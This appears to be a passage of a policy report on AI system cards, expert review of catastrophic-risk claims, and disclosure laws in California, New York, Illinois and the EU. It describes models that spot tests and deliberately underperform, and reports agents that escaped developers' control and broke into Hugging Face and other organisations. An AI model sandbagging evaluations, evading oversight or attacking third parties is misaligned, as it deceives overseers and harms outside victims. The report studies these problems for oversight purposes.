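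An expert who tested only the finished product would not have found the weakness, because versions with the full safeguards refused every request throughout. The correction is good evidence that outside testing works, but weaker evidence that the problem is gone, because SecureBio used the same test before and after. Testing with a new set of requests would show whether OpenAI had fixed the general weakness or only this case.

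Anthropic has one threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one, CB-2, for help with new kinds. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company judged that the models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and in November it judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed the November card and agreed, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. Public documents were therefore enough for one close reader to reach a view, although Mowshowitz is a commentator and not a biologist.

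Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, but organizations have to apply for Mythos. The same biology scores support both release decisions, but Fable is safe only if dangerous requests rarely get past its safeguards, and Mythos is safe only if Anthropic is good at checking applicants. A virologist can't judge whether either condition holds from the model's score on a virology test.

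Google's Gemini 4 Argon report has 12 pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. They cover threat models, an assessment against Google's thresholds, further benchmarks, outside testing and a conclusion. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases these thresholds on the abilities that could pose severe risk in a model without extra protections. Google's tests of the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse are about 25 to 30 pages later, so a specialist has to combine the two parts to judge the release.

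Google's risk assessment depends heavily on which attacks it considered. For the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, Google chose its scenarios using published research, case studies, surveys of experts and its own staff's judgment. It called its estimates of the harm "highly uncertain" because there is little data on past attacks. An outside biologist can dispute these scenarios and judgments only if Google publishes them.

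This table shows where public evidence runs out in a decision of this kind.

| Step | What a specialist can check | What they have to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | Whether the published scenario is realistic | That the provider did not leave out a more likely one |
| Test | Public benchmarks and published methods | The quality of private questions |
| Result | Scores next to those of experts and earlier models | Scores for versions without safeguards, which the public cannot use |
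| Threshold | The wording, and whether a high score fits it | How staff turned a mixture of scores into a yes or no |
| Safeguards | Whether the finished product refuses | What happens when an attacker gets past one layer |
| Decision | The stated conclusion | That worse results would have led to a different one |

A specialist can more easily agree that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. One convincing result is enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, but to show that it lacks one, the provider has to convince readers that its testers tried hard enough and tested the right things.

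Providers can avoid part of this problem by protecting a model as if it were dangerous when they can't rule that out. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under its stricter ASL-3 protections because, as quoted in Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Readers who disagreed about the model's abilities had less reason to dispute that decision. But the more a provider relies on safeguards, the more outside experts need to know about them, and those details are among the most useful to attackers.

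### Page counts

System cards have become very long. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, and the Gemini 4 Argon report has more than 90.

The sections a biologist needs have not grown as fast as the cards themselves. Anthropic's tests of chemical and biological risk took up 16 pages of the Opus 4 card in 2025. OpenAI's section on biological capabilities in the GPT-6.2 card is the same length, and the 12 pages in Google's Argon card also cover radiological and nuclear risk. Much of a long card is about other subjects. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers jailbreaks, health questions, deception and how well people can monitor the model before reaching severe risks on page 71.

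Those other subjects are worth covering, but page count is a poor measure of whether an expert can check a particular claim. Google's 12 pages would be more useful than 30 if they included a sample question, the elicitation methods and the results that would have changed Google's conclusion.

Cards also change after release. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026, and revised the section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) six days later. In the revision, OpenAI clarified which tests it had created after training and said more about their limitations. Anyone who judged the release before then had less information to work with.

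### Abilities that tests miss

Even a fully documented test can miss an ability that a model has. OpenAI acknowledged in its o3 report that evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts or tools might reveal further abilities.

Tests of safeguards have a similar limit. If testers try 300 attacks and none succeeds, they can be fairly confident only that the true success rate is below 1%, because a 1% rate would still produce 300 failures in a row about 5% of the time. At a 1% rate, a million attempts would produce about 10,000 successes. The 1% bound also assumes that real attackers try the same kinds of attack as the testers. OpenAI similarly warned in its September revision that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

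Results also go out of date. A 2025 trial by the research group Active Site found that help from AI models gave novices no clear advantage in laboratory work. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), working with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, a policy research institute, examined the novices' conversations with the models. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, for example about which materials or method to use, and that 2026 models are more accurate. The trial was a fair test of mid-2025 models, but a provider can't use it to show that a model released now is safe.

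After Opus 4 came out, Epoch AI reviewed eight companies' biological tests. It found that most were publicly described benchmarks, that models soon scored near the top of them, and that it was uncertain what they showed about real-world risk.

### Models that behave differently when tested

According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each. In a test, a model might refuse more requests than it would from a real user, or hide an ability.

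Suppose a model can answer 70% of the questions on a test. It recognizes 30% of them as test questions and deliberately gets all of those wrong, so it scores 49%. If the provider's threshold is 60%, the model appears to be below it when it should be above. A second provider might also report 49% for a weaker model that answered as well as it could. An expert who had only the two scores couldn't tell the models apart.

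Google and OpenAI both now report on this problem. Google's Argon report has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance within its chapter on biological and other weapons. OpenAI's Astra card covers "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how its work will be graded or rewarded. These sections help experts but can't fully resolve the problem, because testers can count the times a model writes that it suspects a test, but a model may suspect one without writing it down.

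### Incidents during development

A system card describes the version the provider is releasing, but some of the best evidence about risk comes from accidents with other versions, including models the provider uses only internally.

In its September 2026 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. METR's outside testing had produced results consistent with Anthropic's assessment of its models. An expert who saw only the test results in the card, and not the incidents, might have kept the earlier, lower estimate.

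OpenAI had to address a similar gap after the Hugging Face break-in. In the Astra card, it had reported on whether the model would exploit a honeypot, a trap that testers set to see if a model will misbehave. The September revision explained how this test related to the model's training and to the break-in. The connection to training matters because a model trained on something similar to the trap may avoid it without being any more trustworthy elsewhere.

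A list of incidents would help, but experts would also need to know how much the models had been used. Two serious incidents in a thousand tasks would be alarming, but the same number in ten million might be less so, depending on the harm. Experts would also need to know how good the company was at noticing incidents, because a company with poor monitoring will have fewer to report.

### Do other industries publish less?

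Providers can fairly reply that few companies publish hundreds of pages about the dangers of their own products. Airline passengers, for example, can't read the manufacturer's test results before boarding and wouldn't expect to. Google DeepMind says readers can see "the full results" of its evaluations in its safety reports.

The reply is true of only some AI companies. DeepSeek had reported no tests of chemical or biological risk for its R1 model when the Future of Life Institute made its comparison in July 2025. Reed and colleagues also found that some companies had published no report for their main model, or too little to compare with STREAM.

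Aircraft makers and drug companies must also satisfy regulators. An aviation authority examines a new airliner's tests and can refuse to certify it, so passengers don't have to judge the evidence. In medicine, the public has both a regulator and published evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company can sell a new drug, then publishes its own scientists' reviews, with some redactions. US law also requires companies to post the results of most drug trials in a public database, including trials that went badly.

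No American agency has to approve a general-purpose model before release, so outside experts must rely on the system card for much of the assurance that a regulator's decision provides for an airliner. Providers correctly point out that they publish more about their products' dangers than most manufacturers do, but experts need more from them because nobody else has approved the product. Even a full list of scores would leave out the model's answers, the private test questions and the reasons for the final release decision, all of which a drug regulator would expect to see in some form.

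### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could measure how much having only the public documents limits experts. They would recruit specialists in one risk area, such as biology, and randomly give each either a provider's public card or the full file. The file would include the private questions, samples of the model's answers, details of the safeguards and a record of incidents. Each specialist would then say whether they agreed with the provider's rating, whether they thought the safeguards were adequate, how confident they were and which evidence had persuaded them.

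METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing so far to a test of whether outside experts can judge risk from what is published. However, they give one organization's view, and no separate group of experts worked from the public version of the reports.

The two groups might agree only because both trust the provider, so the researchers should also add known mistakes to copies of the file, such as a faulty answer key or a test in which the staff barely tried to get good results from the model. They would prepare the public card from the same altered evidence, in the way the provider normally does. If 60% of experts with the full file noticed a mistake, compared with 30% of those with the card, a study with about 40 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Specialists are scarce, so it would be more practical to have each person judge several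 models, some from the card and some from the file.

If both groups found the same mistakes and reached the same conclusions, the public card would be enough for that risk. If the full file changed people's minds, the researchers could see which documents made the difference. The provider could publish those that were safe to publish and show the rest to outside assessors. But if the experts with the full file disagreed widely with one another, publishing more wouldn't be enough, because the field would still lack an agreed way to tell from the evidence whether a model is safe to release.

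## Whether legal duties improve disclosure

Until recently, most of what experts knew about a model came from documents its provider published voluntarily. The European Union and three American states have now passed laws requiring some of this disclosure, and the first disputes over those laws are under way.

### What companies disclosed voluntarily

Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has measured what companies disclose. ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model.) Each edition scores a company and its main model on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, with one point for each yes. For example, a company earns a point for stating how much computing power it used for training, and another for disclosing its policy on suing outside researchers who test the model in good faith.

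*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions on what went into the model, such as data, labor and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and the company's tests, and 36 cover what happens after release. Two researchers score each question separately and discuss any disagreement. The company then sees its draft score and can correct it or disclose more.

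| Year | Companies scored | Average | Highest | Source of information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies filed reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies filed reports; researchers compiled the other six |

Changes in method explain a good part of both the rise and the fall. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to answer the questions directly, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the researchers kept only nine questions unchanged, revised 36 and added 55 new ones. Some questions became harder. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development.

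The researchers also scored four companies for the first time in 2025. DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without these four, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point fall.

Still, some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The score of Mistral, a French company, fell by 37 points and Meta's by 29, while Amazon's fell by only 2 and IBM's rose. Harder questions can't fully explain such different results, although Mistral may have lost some points because it didn't file its own report in 2025.

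IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and disclosed six things that no other company did. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions than the public does. Even IBM is inconsistent, since researchers have found no EU training-data summary for some of its newer models. Cohere signed Canada's voluntary code, as IBM did, but declined to take part in the index, so signing the code is evidently a poor guide to how much a company discloses.

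Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how their models are used and affect people. They scored an average of 9 on the 34 questions about what went into the model. Midjourney and Mistral scored 0, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. If so, publicity alone will not lead them to disclose much more.

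Companies can also stop answering researchers' requests for information. In 2024, 74% of the companies contacted agreed to file a report, but only 30% did in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that refused said its team was too busy. Another thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, even though the top-scoring company also sells to businesses.

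The index shows that companies disclose more when asked specific questions. After seeing their draft scores in 2025, companies clarified or added enough information to raise their scores by almost 10 points on average. Some information had therefore been missing because nobody had compiled it, not because it was secret. A law that requires answers to precise questions could get the same information from companies that ignore the researchers.

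The companies prepared their 2025 reports in May and June, before the EU's duties took effect that August and before any of the American laws discussed here. The 2025 scores are therefore best read as a record of voluntary disclosure. Signatories of the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly on matters such as usage policies. But the final code came out in July 2025, after the reports were prepared, so the companies that signed may already have been more open.

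### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases such a model or a substantially modified version. The report must give the model's intended uses, general restrictions on its use, the languages and types of output it supports, its release date and a way to contact the company. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

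Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and anything else they did to follow their safety framework. They can put all of this in a system card.

A large developer could arguably satisfy SB 53's requirement to "summarize" by writing that it tested whether its model could help make biological weapons, that the model stayed below the company's threshold, and that one outside organization was involved. An expert couldn't check any of these claims, and the law doesn't require the developer to publish a sample question, a margin of error or the outside organization's findings.

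The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with weapons, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. This definition excludes an agent that leaks a small business's customer records and a chatbot that gives one person dangerous medical advice.

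SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and anything that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of information they removed and why, and they must keep the unredacted text for five years.

Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, the use of outside evaluators and the security of unreleased weights. The developer sets the thresholds and decides what happens when a model crosses one. It can also change the framework, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

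Finally, developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. A company might therefore escape a penalty if it honestly relied on a weak test, but less easily if it hid a bad result.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act has much in common with SB 53. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The bill text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes a section on rulemaking authority, so officials may be able to fill in details that the legislature left vague. Legislators cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million before the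 act took effect, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports.

The RAISE Act doesn't treat a company as a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts or builds on someone else's model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A business that turns such a model into a shopping assistant therefore has no duty under the act to pass the provider's warnings on to its customers.

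From January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 also requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit whether they have complied with the law and whether their internal controls work. The auditor must describe every deviation and recommend improvements (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The company has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the report to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency.

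Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes SB 315's audit requirement as a change from relying on developers' own accounts to independent verification. That is true of compliance with a company's framework, but the auditor isn't required to decide whether a model is safe, so a company that commits to little in its framework can pass without doing much.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
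| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Same | All general-purpose models, with more duties for those posing systemic risk |
| What the public gets at release | Intended uses and restrictions; from large developers, risk summaries | Intended uses and restrictions | Risk summaries and the role of outside evaluators | Training-data summary |
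| Public safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers | Not required |
| Published audit | No | No | Yes, redacted | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents to officials | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay, for models posing systemic risk |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of yearly sales for large companies |

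The EU's documentation form and safety reports give regulators far more information than they give the public. The American laws require more public information about severe risks but almost none about training data, which California covers in the separate law that xAI is challenging.

The EU's fines can also be much larger. For a company with $50 billion in yearly sales, a $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of sales, whereas a fine of 3% of yearly sales would be $1.5 billion. In the United States, only state officials can seek fines under the state acts. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under theirs, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

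### How much of the missing information do the laws cover?

By a rough count, SB 53 relates to about a dozen of the index's 100 questions, including those on risk thresholds, outside evaluation, security of model weights and whistleblower protection. Most of the subjects on which companies were least open in 2025 fall outside those questions.

| Information that was often missing in 2025 | Do these four laws require providers to publish it? |
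| --- | --- |
| Sources of training data | Partly, in the EU's training-data summary |
| Computing power used in training | No, though EU authorities can ask for it |
| Prompts and code needed to rerun a safety test | No |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | No |
| How many people use the model, and for what | No |

The size thresholds leave out some companies too, because legislators wanted to spare smaller ones. Midjourney's image models may well fall below 10²⁶ operations, so the American laws might not improve disclosure at one of the index's two lowest scorers.

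### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the law's requirements. The company promised to assess every new model for four kinds of risk: offensive cyber abilities; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each model would get a tier from one to three in each category, with particular precautions for each tier. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards gave a tier for any of the four risks.

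OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to severe risks. It said the newer document explains how those practices fit particular regulations.

This reply is partly convincing for cybersecurity. OpenAI had publicly rated Astra Critical, its highest level, so readers knew how dangerous the company thought the model was, even without a tier. The reply is less convincing for loss of control. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk, so OpenAI's older ratings can't replace the missing tier. The public also needed information about loss of control most, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks before Astra's release.

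If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it may have failed to follow its own framework. If it assigned them but kept them private, whether that is a violation depends on whether a summary of results has to include them. OpenAI's reply doesn't make clear which happened. SB 53 also doesn't define how to count violations, so three releases without tiers could mean three fines or, if each category counts separately, twelve.

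The episode is a point in favor of legal duties. The Midas Project could spot the problem without confidential access by comparing a company's promise with three system cards, and the law made the inconsistency a possible offense.

But it also revealed a weakness in SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that under the law it is "totally up to" developers "to choose what the rules are". If OpenAI had promised only to "consider loss of control where appropriate", it could have released the same three system cards without giving the Midas Project a case.

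### A hack below the reporting threshold

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. Yet California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

A cyberattack on another company can easily fall outside the law's definition of a "critical safety incident." Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they cause death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its own developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

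OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar ones within days. This is evidence for voluntary disclosure, though not very strong evidence in OpenAI's case, because according to California's later lawsuit, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which could have gone public itself.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked the state in August to extend the law to models in training and testing. The change would require developers to watch for behavior that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed. But the company had just revealed an embarrassing incident that a less open rival could have kept quiet, so it had a commercial reason to want every developer to follow the same rule.

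The public might not learn much even about a reportable incident. SB 53 exempts from California's public records law both incident reports and the summaries of risks from internal models that large developers must send to the state, normally every three months. From January 2027, the state will publish information about incidents once a year, but only in anonymized, combined form. Officials may learn a great deal from these reports, but outside experts won't be able to connect an incident to a model.

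### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older statutes rather than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and a section of the Civil Code lets officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers a community.

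Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. But according to the complaint, OpenAI removed safeguards during testing, and in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint also says that OpenAI broke its internal policies and recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

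No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The complaint, however, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

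The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or what it counts as losing control. But experts wanted this information, and an investigation revealed it, which a disclosure law with a narrow definition of "incident" would not have done.

The Unfair Competition Law is broader than SB 53. It covers any misleading business statement, with no need to show a catastrophic risk, so California could have sued over false safety claims before SB 53 existed. Its maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, much less than SB 53's $1 million, but a court can count many violations when a company misleads many people.

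Companies may avoid making safety claims at all, because the attorney general can check a statement such as "we monitor every test" against their records. SB 53 partly prevents this silence by requiring large developers to publish a framework and risk summaries, but they can still word those documents cautiously.

### The AI Office's requests

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the AI Act. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models posing systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then, but the requests show that it now expects companies to have their documentation ready. The office has also opened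 channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models.

In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organizations, including whether any of the victims were in the EU. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson would say only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

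The Commission may lack jurisdiction because the AI Act exempts research and the attacks happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October.

A formal investigation could make companies answer questions that system cards don't address. But the answers go to officials, so university researchers may learn nothing until the Commission publishes a decision. If these cases lead to fines or public findings, other providers will have a reason to document their tests more carefully. So far the EU has requested information, but it is too early to tell whether the public will know more as a result.

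### A minimum standard and its side effects

The rise in EU training-data summaries during 2026 is the best evidence that legal duties increase disclosure. However, the large providers' low grades show that a duty to publish doesn't guarantee useful information.

Supporters of legal duties can also point out that companies can easily abandon voluntary transparency. AI21 Labs could drop its energy figures, and Meta could fall from first in the index to near the bottom among companies that were scored every year, without breaking any rule. A legal minimum prevents this for the subjects it covers. It also protects the more open companies, because rivals can no longer save money or avoid criticism by publishing nothing.

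A ban on false statements makes each document more believable. Before SB 53, a provider that exaggerated its safety work mainly risked its reputation and possibly a suit under consumer law. Now an outside expert reading a risk summary knows that the company could also be fined specifically for such exaggeration. The fine is small for a large company, but executives may worry more about a public finding that they misled people about catastrophic risk.

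The case against SB 53's approach is that it punishes companies for breaking promises without requiring them to make good ones. Suppose one provider promises to test every model for loss of control and publish the score, while another promises to "take appropriate steps". If both skip the test, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, even though the public learns equally little about both models. The first provider therefore has a legal reason to make its promises as vague as the second's.

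Illinois's audits could make this worse. The auditor would list the first provider's missing test as a deviation and might give the second provider a clean report. A reader who compared the two audits would then trust the wrong provider.

OpenAI's two frameworks suggest another danger, that companies will write one document to comply with the law and use a different one to make decisions. If that becomes normal, experts will spend their time checking promises that have little to do with how a company decides whether to release a model.

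These side effects follow from letting providers write the rules, and a law could require specific facts instead. The index gained answers through precise questions, and the EU's template fixes the headings providers must fill in. But headings are not enough if a company can put a vague sentence under each one. If a legislature specifies the exact tests, though, they may be out of date within a year.

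### Evidence that would separate the effects

Researchers could test whether the laws work by scoring each provider's old and new system cards on the same questions, half on subjects the law covers and half on subjects it doesn't. Another index average would not settle this, especially if the questions change again.

Suppose there are 20 questions of each kind. Before the law, a provider answers 8 of the questions on covered subjects and 6 of the others. Different results afterward would point to different effects:

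| Covered subjects | Other subjects | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises from 8 to 15 | Rises from 6 to 7 | The law increased disclosure |
| Rises from 8 to 15 | Rises from 6 to 13 | The provider became more open for some other reason |
| Rises from 8 to 15 | Falls from 6 to 2 | The provider treats the legal minimum as the maximum |
| Stays at 8 | Stays at 6 | The law only made existing practice compulsory |

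Comparing subjects within one provider's disclosures works better than comparing states, because a provider usually publishes one system card for everyone. It also avoids comparing large companies with small ones that fall below the thresholds.

To find out whether SB 53 rewards vagueness, researchers could count the promises in each safety framework that an outsider could prove false. They would count "we will assign every model a tier from one to three" but not "we take a careful approach." A fall in the number after January 2026 would support the critics. SB 53 makes this easier to track because companies must publish and explain each material change to a framework. Changes that follow a penalty or a public accusation would be the most informative. If other providers remove their risk tiers after seeing what happened to OpenAI, that would suggest the law is discouraging precise promises.

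Illinois's audit reports will give the first regular evidence on whether companies keep the promises they publish. Readers should compare the number of promises a company broke with the number it made that were precise enough to check, because a company that breaks 5 of 100 such promises may deserve more trust than one that makes only 3 and keeps them all.

In the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and Anthropic gave outside assessors much more access, although no law required it. Any improvement in disclosure measured at the end of 2026 would therefore reflect the attack as well as SB 53. Documents from the first half of the year are a better test of the law, because it was in force and the attack hadn't yet happened. But few frontier models came out in those months, so any conclusions would rest on a small number of system cards.
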